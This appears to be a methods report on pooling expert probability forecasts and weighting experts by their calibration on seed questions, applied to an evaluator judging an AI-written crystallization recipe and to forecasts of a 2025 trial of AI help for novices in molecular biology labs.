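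A linear pool can have two peaks, which may be right for the lysozyme recipe, although some analysts consider it a fault. If half the panel thinks the recipe has a fatal flaw and half thinks it is sound, the pool should show one peak at zero successes and another around ten, with little in between.

The analyst should calculate the probability each expert's judgment implies for the outcome of interest, then average those probabilities. Averaging the experts' success rates before calculating the chance over several runs would again treat a mean rate as the true one. Suppose one expert is sure that each run has a 10% chance of success and another is sure it has a 90% chance. The chances they imply of at least one success in five runs average 70%, but using the mean rate of 50% for every run would give 97%.

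### Averaging yes-or-no forecasts

For a single event, such as at least one success in 20 runs, each expert gives one probability, and the analyst can average these in several ways. For 0.01 and 0.99, an example from Colson and Cooke, the arithmetic mean is 0.5. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is 0.0995, and the harmonic mean is only 0.0198. But the last two are not yet usable forecasts. If one expert gives success a chance of 0.01 and the other 0.99, their chances of failure are 0.99 and 0.01, so the geometric mean for failure is also 0.0995. The two outcomes would then have a total probability of only 0.2. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.5 for each, and the same happens with the harmonic mean. The choice matters when the experts are not mirror images of each other:

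| Kind of average | 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| Geometric, before rescaling | 0.0995 | 0.07 |
| Geometric, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Harmonic, before rescaling | 0.0198 | 0.02 |
| Harmonic, rescaled | 0.5 | 0.03 |

Taking the rescaled geometric mean is equivalent to averaging the experts' log odds. The log odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is −4.6 for 0.01 and 0 for 0.5. These average to −2.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.09. An evaluator who tightens safeguards when the risk exceeds 10% would tighten them if using the arithmetic mean, 0.26, but not if using the rescaled geometric mean.

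The argument for pooling log odds is that a very low probability may reflect real knowledge. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person has looked under the first bed and another under the second, and each divides nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. A linear pool gives the third bed a probability of about 50%. A geometric pool gives it about 95%, because each person has almost ruled out a different bed.

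The same property is a weakness if the low probability is just overconfidence. One expert who answers zero forces the geometric pool to zero, whatever the others answer (*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*). A linear pool limits how far such an expert can lower the result. With ten equally weighted experts, one who gives a 90% chance of success keeps the result at 9% or more, even if the others all answer zero. This is a good reason for an evaluator worried about missing a dangerous ability to prefer the linear pool.

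Sometimes the right combined forecast lies outside the range of the experts' forecasts. Suppose everyone agrees that one new recipe in five works. One expert then tests the salt concentration and another tests the protein, and each result raises that expert's probability from 20% to 50%. Each result multiplies the odds by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. If the tests provide independent evidence, together they multiply the odds by sixteen, to 4:1, or 80%. Any average of the two forecasts gives 50%, and so does adding their log odds. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that adding log odds counts the shared starting point twice unless the analyst subtracts it once.

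*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that linear pools of yes-or-no forecasts are on average not extreme enough. It also quotes a 1993 conclusion that simple averages seem to work as well as more complex methods. Panel members who have read the same recipe and learned from the same textbooks share much of their evidence, so pushing their average towards 0 or 1 would be risky without seed questions to show how far to go.

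Direct comparisons have not established whether averaging probabilities or averaging log odds works better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combined five runs of an AI forecaster on each question and found that averaging log odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. The paper also proves that the Brier score of averaged probabilities is never worse than the average score of the separate forecasts, but the proof does not extend to log odds. However, forecasts from repeated runs of one system differ less than those of a chemist and an engineer would.

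### Three ways to let experts talk

Discussion can reveal that one expert has misread the question, which no formula can do, but it creates other problems. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019) lists several: junior experts defer to senior ones, a strong personality or a like-minded pair dominates, and the wish to agree makes the group overconfident. Just hearing a number can shift people's answers. In an experiment run on ten training courses, participants gave probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million and more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales. Those who considered 8 million first gave higher average probabilities on both questions, with one exception in one course.

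The Delphi method avoids these pressures by keeping the experts apart. They answer a questionnaire anonymously, a facilitator shares the group's answers with them, and they answer again. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note that the answers often converge without becoming more accurate, and that feedback seems to help more when it includes the experts' reasons. Misunderstandings are hard to clear up because the experts cannot question each other directly.

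In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the experts meet and try to agree on a single distribution. After training, they describe their evidence and any stake they have in the outcome, then privately write down a lowest and highest value, a median and quartiles. The facilitator turns these into curves and shows them to the group. The experts discuss the differences and settle on the distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to them, which lets them agree without giving up their own opinions. The facilitator then checks the distribution's implications with them.

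IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. As in SHELF, the experts first answer in private and then discuss everyone's answers, but they do not have to agree. They then revise their answers in private, and the analyst combines the revised answers by formula. The formula can use equal or performance weights, so IDEA is easy to use with the classical model.

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* asks whose probability distribution each combined distribution is. A linear pool does not represent any one person's beliefs, and a negotiated distribution may be a compromise that nobody fully believes. An evaluator can accept this if the combined distributions are well calibrated, which can be checked only on questions with known answers.

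### The Australian reliability study

Hemming and colleagues combined IDEA with the classical model in the Skua elicitation for the Australian Department of Defence, and measured what each step added. They invited 113 people, from new graduates to principal engineers, and 23 agreed to take part. The experts received 17 target and 15 seed questions by email and had two and a half weeks to answer. Three then dropped out. The other 20 each attended one of two workshops, which lasted two days, where they saw everyone's ranges, discussed each question and revised their answers in private.

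Most of the seeds were about past events whose answers were publicly available, and this nearly ruined the test. The questionnaire linked to the sources, which the experts were not supposed to open, but some did by mistake. Others already knew an answer. The analysts had to exclude 11 people from the scoring and also dropped a duplicate question, which left nine experts and 14 seeds.

Before the discussion, a typical expert's 90% ranges contained the true value for only five of the 14 seed questions (36%). Only one of the nine experts had a calibration score above 0.05.

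| Judgments | True values inside the 90% ranges | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual experts, before discussion | typically 5 of 14 | eight of nine at or below 0.05 | 1.21 or more | 0.10 or less |
| Equal weights, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Best performance weights, before discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 1.07 | 0.71 |
| Equal weights, after discussion | 13 of 14 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.49 |

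Pooling the experts' judgments made by far the largest difference. The experts' ranges were too narrow and erred in different directions, so when one expert's range missed the true value, another's usually contained it. The pooled ranges covered both, but they were about twice as wide as a typical expert's.

Weighting experts by performance recovered some of that precision. The resulting 90% ranges contained no more true values than the equal-weight ranges, but they were narrower by 8 to 18% of the background range. The small rise in calibration, from 0.53 to 0.66, reflects only where the true values fell inside the ranges.

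Discussion improved the individual experts' judgments more than the combined ones. Eight of the nine experts improved their calibration scores, typically because their ranges contained two or three more true values, though six still scored below 0.05. Seven moved their best estimates closer to the truth. The equal-weight pool improved slightly, but all four versions of performance weighting scored lower than before, and the two that used global weights fell below the equal-weight pool. The facilitators also recorded more than 207 reasons why losses might be higher or lower in Australia, information that percentiles don't provide.

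With only nine experts, these results are suggestive at best. The performance weights were tested on the same seed questions used to set them, which gave them an advantage. No comparison group revised its answers without a discussion, so some of the improvement may come from experts simply reconsidering their answers. The finding about pooling is the most secure because it does not depend on weights or discussion. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) also found in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that pooled judgments almost always beat individual ones.

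### Agreement or arithmetic?

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* tested both methods on the same people. Three specialists in motor neurone disease answered ten seed questions alone and then again as a SHELF group. For each seed, the analysts calculated performance weights from the other nine.

| Method | Squared error of medians (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
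|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF did best on the two scores based on the whole distribution, and the classical model had the most accurate medians. But the comparison favours SHELF, because its experts were answering for the second time and had a facilitator in the room to explain the questions. SHELF's distributions were also narrower, which could mean that the experts had learned from each other or that they had become overconfident together.

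Discussion can fix some problems that weighting cannot, as one expert's results show. This expert's answers were very different from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages, and the classical model gave the expert no weight. Without those four questions, the same expert would have received 45%, the largest share of the three. In the group meeting, the expert's views on these questions moved closer to the others'. If the scale confused the expert, the classical model discarded the expert's medical knowledge because of the questions' format.

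In the largest of these tests of discussion, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues used IDEA in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten forecast political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release a Kurdish rebel leader by a certain date. Most participants' Brier scores improved after discussion, and they became more confident. Those who commented more and shared more material had better scores, though keen participants may simply be better forecasters. Here too, no group revised its forecasts without discussion for comparison. In the one year with enough data, performance weights slightly improved the forecasts of a group of previous top performers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

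Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, know of no experiment large enough to show whether the classical model, IDEA or SHELF works best. For the lysozyme panel, a mix of these methods seems sensible. The experts first answer all the questions privately, then discuss what the target question means and what they know about the recipe. Finally, they privately revise their answers to the target question, and the analyst pools them.

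Whether the experts should also discuss the seed questions is harder to decide. If they do, their revised seed answers partly measure the group, and the differences between experts that performance weights rely on may shrink. If they don't, the analyst applies weights based on individual answers to target answers given after a discussion. But this at least tests each expert separately. To see how much the discussion and the weighting matter, the analyst can pool the target answers from before and after the discussion, using both equal weights and performance weights for each set. If all four results fall on the same side of the evaluator's threshold, the choice among them does not affect the decision.

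## What the databases show about experts and about weighting

People who commission an elicitation rarely learn whether the answers to the target questions were right, but they do learn how the experts did on the seed questions. Analysts who use the classical model have kept those results for decades, building a large record of how well specialists judge uncertainty in their own fields.

Cooke and Goossens published the first collection, which covers 45 studies up to 2006. It holds more than 67,000 judgments, of which over 40% concern volcanoes and dams and about 30% concern nuclear safety. The early studies vary widely in design, with between 5 and 55 seed questions. Later studies are more alike and better documented, so most recent analyses use only those.

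| Collection | Studies | Experts | Seed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2006 | 45 | 521 | 5 to 55 per study |
| 2006 to March 2015 | 33 | 320 | 369 |
| 2006 to 2019, including most or all of the 33 | 49 | 530 | 580 |
| All panels by 2025 | 107 | about 11 per panel | about 14 per panel |

Colson and Cooke excluded two large bodies of work from the 33 studies: the continuing elicitations at the Montserrat volcano and the World Health Organization's study of food-borne disease, which spread 72 experts over 134 panels. They did so because their analysis treats panels as independent, and the same people sat on many of these panels.

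### How well individual experts do

About three quarters of the 530 experts had a calibration score below 0.05, according to Cooke and colleagues. If all had been perfectly calibrated, fewer than one in twenty would have scored that low.

In *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, Cooke (2013) calculates that a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time, has just a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 on ten seed questions. About 75% of the real experts scored that low, so many of them must have been worse calibrated than this hypothetical expert, because their ranges were even narrower or their medians were also consistently too high or too low.

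In the 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times that of the worst expert on the same panel. If the best expert scores 0.4, that ratio puts the worst at about 0.0000004, roughly the score of an expert whose ranges miss eight or nine of ten true values.

Even a strong panel can include an expert with a very low score. Eleven fisheries specialists assessed the threat of Asian carp to Lake Erie, and nine scored above 0.05, an unusually good result. *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation* lists their scores, which run from 0.76 down to 0.000002. If crystallographers are like the other specialists in the database, an evaluator who consults only one about the lysozyme recipe has only about a one in four chance of getting ranges that would pass the usual test.

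### Skill or luck?

An expert might score low on ten questions by accident, perhaps because they were tired or the questions suited somebody else. The random expert hypothesis holds that all the differences within a panel come from such accidents. Cooke and colleagues tested it by shuffling the answers.

For each seed question, they randomly assigned the panel's answers to an equal number of imaginary experts. Each imaginary expert therefore had one answer to every question, drawn from a mix of real experts. They scored this scrambled panel like a real one and repeated the shuffle 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies.

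If some experts are better than others, shuffling should spread their good answers across the panel. Suppose one expert on a panel of ten gives good ranges and the other nine give ranges that are far too narrow. After a shuffle, about one in ten of each imaginary expert's answers is good, so all of them score badly. The real panel, with its one good expert, has a higher average score than almost any shuffled panel.

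The real panel's average calibration score exceeded those of 95% of its scrambled versions in 20 of the 49 studies; luck alone would produce that result in two or three. It exceeded the median scrambled score in 42 studies, compared with the 24 or 25 expected by luck. Cooke and colleagues estimate that the random expert hypothesis may still be true for about a fifth of the panels, whose members may be equally good or equally bad. Differences between experts tended to be clearer in studies with more seed questions.

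These results are strong evidence that an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on others in the same study. They don't directly measure performance on target questions, which may differ from the seeds in difficulty or subject.

Even if the random expert hypothesis is false, equal weights could be as good as performance weights, though Cooke and colleagues argue otherwise. Experts can differ in lasting ways while ten seed questions are still too few to estimate good weights. Or their errors may cancel so well in an equal-weight pool that performance weighting adds little. Whether weighting helps therefore has to be tested separately.

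### Testing weights on the questions that set them

The easiest test is in-sample, which means scoring the combined forecasts on the same seed questions that set the weights. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and the Nebraska study was the only exception. With global weights, the product of calibration and information was typically 3.4 times as high as with equal weights. With item weights it was 3.9 times as high. Giving all the weight to the highest-scoring expert was typically 1.8 times as good as equal weighting. (These are geometric means, in which a fourfold gain in one study and a fourfold loss in another cancel out.)

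The older studies look similar. In 27 of the 45, the performance-weighted combination scored higher than both the equal-weight combination and the best expert. In another 15, it gave all the weight to the best expert. The equal-weight combination scored highest in one study, on ammonia, and the best expert scored higher than both combinations in two.

In one of the 45 studies, on how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts scored terribly, and so did every way of combining their answers. Weighting cannot correct the result when every expert is badly wrong in the same direction. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the questions and answers, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the poor scores to bad luck and a small panel.

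Calibration weighting's in-sample win is not very surprising, because the analyst chose the cut-off to perform best on those same questions. A serious test needs questions that were not used to set the weights.

### Holding questions back

Because the targets are rarely observed, analysts test the weights by cross-validation on the seed questions. They set the weights with some of the questions, the training set, and compare the weighted and equal-weight forecasts on the rest, the test set.

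Choosing the sizes of the training and test sets involves a trade-off. If the training set is small, the analyst can hardly tell good experts from bad ones, and the weights vary widely from one set of questions to the next. If the test set is small, the score depends on just one or two results. Colson and Cooke found that the variation in weights shrank steadily until about 70% of the questions were in the training set, and little after that. They settled on 80% for training and 20% for testing, partly because weights based on eight of ten questions closely resemble those the actual study would use.

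Ten seed questions can be split into eight for training and two for testing in 45 ways. For each split, the analyst calculates weights from the training questions, uses them to combine the experts' answers to the test questions, and scores the combination. The analyst then compares the average score over all 45 splits with the average for equal weights. A single split would provide almost no information, because with two test questions the calibration score can take only five values. The score is 0.94 if one true value falls below its median and the other above, with both inside the 90% ranges, and 0.007 if both fall below the 5th percentile or both above the 95th.

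On this test, performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of it winning in at least that many would be less than one in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later applied the same test to the 49 studies, and performance weighting won in 42. If the results for the original 33 did not change, it won in all 16 added studies. Even with a true success rate of 26 in 33, the chance of that would be only about 2%. The newer studies may have been better run, or the result may have been luck.

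The gain from performance weighting was smaller on the test questions than in-sample. For the 33 studies, the typical ratio of the performance-weighted score to the equal-weighted score fell from 3.4 to 1.4. For the 49 studies the ratio was 1.6, and that gain came entirely from higher information scores. The average calibration score on the test questions was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

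Cooke and colleagues consider this loss of calibration modest and say the method gains information without sacrificing accuracy, which seems too generous. On two test questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score about 0.56 on average. Someone whose 90% ranges contained only 75% of the true values, with equally many misses above and below, would score about 0.44. Other faults can also lower the score, so we can't infer the exact coverage from it. But the performance-weighted ranges were probably too narrow on average, while the equal-weight ranges were about right.

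Whether performance weighting is better therefore depends on what the user needs. If information doubles and calibration falls by a fifth, the product of the two scores rises by about 60%, which is a clear improvement under the classical model. An engineer choosing a pump may agree, because a range half as wide is more useful even if the true value falls outside it a little more often. An evaluator who wants to avoid missing a dangerous ability has more reason to worry about true values that fall outside the range.

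### A study where weighting worked and one where it failed

Colson and Cooke pick out two studies, Biol_Agent and San Diego, that looked promising in-sample but did very differently on held-back questions. The table gives calibration first, then information.

| | Biol_Agent | San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and seed questions | 12 and 12 | 8 and 10 |
| Equal weights, in-sample | 0.41, 0.24 | 0.33, 1.07 |
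| Global performance weights, in-sample | 0.68, 0.61 | 0.88, 0.69 |
| Highest-scoring expert | 0.31, 1.00 | 0.03, 1.12 |
| Weighted score divided by equal-weight score, in-sample | about 4 | 1.7 |
| The same ratio on held-back questions | 2.0 | 0.44 |

In Biol_Agent, the advantage of weighting generally grew as the training set included more questions, but in San Diego weighting was a disadvantage at every training set size, from one question to nine.

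Colson and Cooke do not examine the causes in depth, but the table contains a clue. Biol_Agent had an expert who was both well calibrated and informative, so the weighting could favor that expert. The highest-scoring expert in San Diego would fail the usual calibration test. The weighted combination still reached 0.88 because it mixed experts whose errors happened to balance on those ten questions, but it was less informative than the equal-weight combination. That balance could easily be lost on new questions.

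The wider data fit this explanation. Across the 33 studies, the calibration of the best expert was the best predictor of the out-of-sample gain. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted combination typically did 1.54 times as well as the equal-weight one when that expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and 1.14 times as well when it was below. The 49 studies show the same pattern with a dividing line of 0.5, with ratios of 2.1 above it and 1.2 below. The number of experts, the number of seed questions and whether the analyst interviewed experts alone or together made little difference.

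Before using performance weights on the lysozyme panel, an evaluator can therefore check whether at least one or two experts are well calibrated. If so, the weights will probably help. If none are, equal weights are probably just as good, and a high score for the weighted combination deserves suspicion.

### The critics and the leave-one-out test

The decision analyst Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights out-of-sample. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights on the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least nine about one time in five. Lin and Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting. When they applied it to 40 studies a year later, the advantage was no longer significant.

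Cooke replies that the leave-one-out test is biased against performance weights. Removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight in the combination, which is then tested on that same question.

His illustration uses a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance on every toss and another gives heads 20%. The analyst weights them by how probable each expert's forecasts made the observed tosses. After five heads and five tails, the experts have done equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined chance of heads is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The combination then gives the removed tail a chance of 0.32. Similarly, if the analyst removes a head instead, the combination gives that head a chance of 0.32. The weighted forecast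 therefore appears to do worse than the equal-weight forecast, because the probability it gives to all ten tosses is (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about a hundredth, as large.

The illustration overstates the problem because it starts from an exactly even split. If the coin had given seven heads and three tails, the forecast after removing a head would still favour heads, and it would score well on the removed toss. If the analyst adds up the logarithms of the forecast probabilities, the leave-one-out score per toss, averaged over all the sequences a fair coin can produce, is exactly the average score that weights based on nine tosses would get on a new toss. The test is therefore fair on average, and the weighted forecast really is worse than the equal-weight one for a fair coin. This only partly defends Clemen's test, because the classical model scores calibration on a whole set of questions at once.

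Cooke's other objection is stronger. A leave-one-out test combines predictions from sets of weights that can be very different. In a study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, with eight experts and 23 seed questions, one expert received 77% of the weight. Removing a single question could change that to anything from 41% to 100%. But weights that depend this much on one question are unstable, which is a problem for the method's users as well as its critics.

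Other studies have used alternatives to leaving out one question at a time. Cooke split 13 of the older panels in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 comparisons. Flandoli and colleagues held back at least eight questions from each of five datasets and found that performance weights were generally better calibrated than either equal weights or an alternative model of their own. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Colson and Cooke combined these with the 33 newer studies, removed overlaps, and found that it did better in 54 of 73.

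### How much depends on the choice of test

The advice on how to split the questions has changed. In 2013, Cooke recommended using fewer than half the questions for training and leaving at least eight for the test. In 2017, he and Colson recommended using 80% for training, which leaves only two questions out of ten for the test. Both recommendations come with reasons, but the choice between them affects the result.

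| Share of seed questions in the training set | Studies in which weighting won, out of 33 | Typical ratio of weighted to equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 1.22 |
| 20% | 19 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 20 | 1.26 |
| 60% | 24 | 1.31 |
| 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| 90% | 25 | 1.53 |

Weighting does better in every row, but with 20% or 40% of the questions in the training set, its advantage could easily be due to chance. When the results are averaged over all training-set sizes, weighting did better in 23 studies.

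Whether weighting wins in a single study can depend on how the questions are split. In 2013, Cooke used one or two questions to set the weights and scored the result on all of them. Weighting usually won in the early ice-sheet study and usually lost in a study of fistula, in which all eight experts scored poorly. With the 80% split, it lost in the ice-sheet study and won in the fistula study. The cross-validation of a single panel is therefore weak evidence for or against weighting.

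Even the whole database has limited power to show differences in calibration. Cooke calculated how many similar studies it would take to tell two forecasters apart by their average calibration score, if each study had ten test questions. Eleven studies would be enough to distinguish a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain 80% of the true values from one whose ranges contain 60%. It would take 90 studies to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster from one whose ranges contain 80%. Weighted and equal-weight combinations usually differ in calibration by no more than those last two forecasters do.

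Another objection is that the scoring favours the method. The classical model picks weights to maximize calibration times information, and nearly all of these comparisons judge it by that same product. A different score might give a different winner. Lin and Huang used the Brier score, which Cooke rejects because it can rank a badly calibrated forecaster above a perfectly calibrated one. The best independent check so far is the distance between the combined median and the truth, which the method does not try to minimize. Eggstaff and colleagues found the weighted median closer in 74% of 75 million out-of-sample predictions. Those predictions all come from the same 62 studies, split in different ways, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

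Much of the evidence also comes from people who developed or use the method. Delft University of Technology, where Cooke worked, ran or helped to run most of the first 45 studies, and Aspinall and Tim Bedford were independently responsible for a quarter of them. Cooke is an author of both main analyses of the later data, and Thomas Mazzuchi worked on the analysis of the 49 studies and on Eggstaff's. This doesn't make the results wrong, and anyone can download the data and check them. But the two outside teams that rewrote the scoring software, Lin and Cheng's and Flandoli's, got numbers that differ from Excalibur's. Eggstaff's code, corrected after publication, gives exactly the same numbers as Excalibur.

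### Can steadier weights do better?

If weights based on ten questions are unstable, it might help to pull them towards one another. Dharmarathne, Nane and colleagues (2023), in *Shrinking the Variance in Experts’ “Classical” Weights Used in Expert Judgment Aggregation*, tried this with a standard statistical technique called shrinkage. Each expert's new weight is a mixture of the old weight and a panel average:

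> new weight = M × old weight + (1 − M) × average weight

M is close to 1 for an expert whose weight hardly changes from one set of questions to another, and smaller for an expert whose weight varies a lot. In theory, the new weights should be closer on average to the weights that unlimited seed questions would give.

Only a few studies have enough questions for a proper test. Dharmarathne and colleagues used two, with 35 and 31 seed questions. They set the weights on ten questions and scored the combinations on the rest. In the first study, shrinkage barely changed calibration, which was 0.76 with it and 0.75 without. In the second, it lowered an already poor score from 0.015 to 0.004. Information rose slightly in both. They call the result inconclusive and add that it increases confidence in current practice, but two studies are too few for much confidence either way.

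They also asked whether shrinkage could make up for missing questions. In the 49 studies, shrinkage weights based on samples of seven questions gave combinations that scored about as well as standard weights based on the full set, usually ten. This would be useful when an analyst has to throw out a few badly worded questions. However, they measured how much each weight varies by drawing samples of seven from the full set, which an analyst with only seven questions could not do. They also had no questions left for an out-of-sample test.

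### Better single numbers

For users who only want a best guess, Cooke and colleagues report that averaging the experts' medians gives an error 46% larger than using the pool's median with equal weights, and 65% larger with item weights. Using the pool's median instead therefore reduces the error by 32% and 39%, respectively.

Most of that gain comes from asking experts for percentiles and pooling their distributions, which needs no seed questions. Weighting experts by performance instead of equally reduces the typical error by only about another 12%. The performance-weighted median was within 10% of the truth for 94 of 569 forecasts, compared with 81 for the equal-weight median. These comparisons are in-sample, so the real benefit of weighting is probably smaller.

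An evaluator who has no time to write seed questions therefore loses mainly the narrower ranges and the chance to find out that her panel is badly calibrated.

### Bigger panels or better experts

Cooke examined whether larger panels do better, using the 40 panels in the 2025 database with at least ten experts and ten seed questions. These panels included 698 experts, who made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities. For each panel, he looked at the members' average calibration and the error of their averaged medians.

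Members of larger panels tended to be better calibrated, but their averaged medians tended to be further from the truth. Both relationships are weak. Adding people is very unlikely to have improved calibration, since a newcomer does not make the others better judges of uncertainty. Large panels may have worked on different subjects or had better training.

The second result is expected, given the fat tails of experts' errors. Across the 40 panels, averaging the experts' medians gave an average error of more than 23,000 times the true value. Picking the best-calibrated expert in each panel would have reduced it to 6.3 times. Even that overstates the typical error, because a few quantities close to zero can dominate such an average.

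Cooke also compares the average of 23,000 with about 1,500 for the 49 studies, which include many smaller panels, and takes the difference as evidence against large panels. But by his own argument, such averages do not converge as more data are added, and a single forecast like the one in the 40 panels that was wrong by about eight orders of magnitude could account for the whole difference. The wide spread in individual scores better supports his advice to look for "better experts not bigger crowds".

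Agreement among the experts is not a reliable sign of quality either. Cooke counted two experts as agreeing on a question if the truth fell inside both of their 90% ranges or outside both. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues were better calibrated in panels that were well calibrated overall, but worse calibrated in panels that were not. If all ten crystallographers give similar ranges for the lysozyme recipe, the evaluator still needs the seed questions to find out whether the panel is well calibrated.

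### When the targets were later observed

In the most convincing test, researchers would set the weights using seed questions, wait for the answers to the target questions, and then compare the forecasts. Very few cases in the databases come close to this.

In one study, five employees of a Dutch property investment firm gave percentiles for office rents. The 16 seed questions were about published rent indices for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht, and the targets were rents for 15 properties that the firm managed. Cooke and Goossens obtained the actual rents a year later. On the seeds alone, the calibration score was 0.33 for the performance-weighted combination and 0.06 for the equal-weight one. On the seeds and targets together, it was 0.82 for the performance-weighted combination and 0.005 for the equal-weight one.

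The result is encouraging because the gap widened once the target outcomes were known. But the published score for all 31 questions combines seed and target questions, so it doesn't measure performance on the targets alone. The result also depended on giving all the weight to one portfolio manager, and removing any one of eight seed questions would have changed the combination considerably. On the seed questions, the equal-weight medians were slightly closer to the true values.

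Researchers outside Cooke's group have also used future outcomes. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues scored 58 people's forecasts of monitoring results on the Great Barrier Reef. They found that weighting made the group forecasts more informative but no better calibrated. However, they used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them.

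In another study from the first database, option traders predicted each day's opening price on the Amsterdam stock exchange after the market closed the evening before. The targets themselves served as seeds, and every answer was known within a day. The traders' combined forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.95. But they predicted the opening price no better than a simple historical average, because the closing price already reflected whatever the traders knew when the market closed.

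A well-calibrated panel might likewise predict no better than a simple base rate. If 40% of a model's earlier crystallization recipes worked, a forecast based on that figure alone might do as well as ten specialists who have read the new recipe. An evaluator can check this by scoring the simple forecast on the seed questions as if it came from another expert.

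## How well experts have forecast AI-assisted laboratory work

Before the results of a 2025 trial came out, 77 people forecast how much language models would help beginners in the laboratory. Nobody weighted their answers by performance on seed questions, so they weren't a classical-model panel. But the trial is much more relevant to AI-written protocols than Dutch office rents are.

### A trial with 153 beginners

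Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues report that the 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. A randomly assigned half could use the internet but no AI. The other half could also use the newest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone received goals instead of instructions and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

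The three core tasks were to keep human cells growing, to assemble pieces of DNA correctly and to produce a virus that cannot multiply by itself. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed all three (6.6%), as did four of the 77 who also had models (5.2%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
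|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models probably helped a little but may not have helped at all.

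The table also shows how multiplying the success rates for separate steps can underestimate the chance of completing them all. Active Site describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the chances for each. Multiplying the rates in the table gives 1.2% for the internet group and 2.0% for the group with models, far below the actual results. This is partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so the virus rate already includes cell culture. But leaving out the cell culture rate raises the products to only 2.2% and 2.9%. People who succeeded at one of the remaining tasks were evidently more likely to succeed at the other, as a practised technician would be.

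### What the forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a track record of accurate forecasts, usually on subjects outside their own profession), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the groups' median forecasts with the results. The table also includes the assumption that the trial's designers used to decide how many participants they needed.

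| Who | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| The trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

The forecasts for the group with models were too high by more than bad luck among the participants can explain. If each of the 77 participants had an independent 16% chance of success, as the median superforecaster expected, four or fewer would have succeeded only about 0.4% of the time. With a 27% chance, that would happen less than once in a million trials. It is less clear that the forecasts for the internet group were too high. If the true rate had been 12%, the overall median forecast, five or fewer of the 76 would have succeeded 9% of the time.

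The trial gives strong evidence that the forecasters overestimated how many people would finish, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated how much the models would help. The ratio of the superforecasters' median forecasts implies that models would double the success rate, and the ratio of the virologists' medians implies an increase of a third, though these ratios are only a rough guide to what any individual believed. The observed ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both forecasts. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

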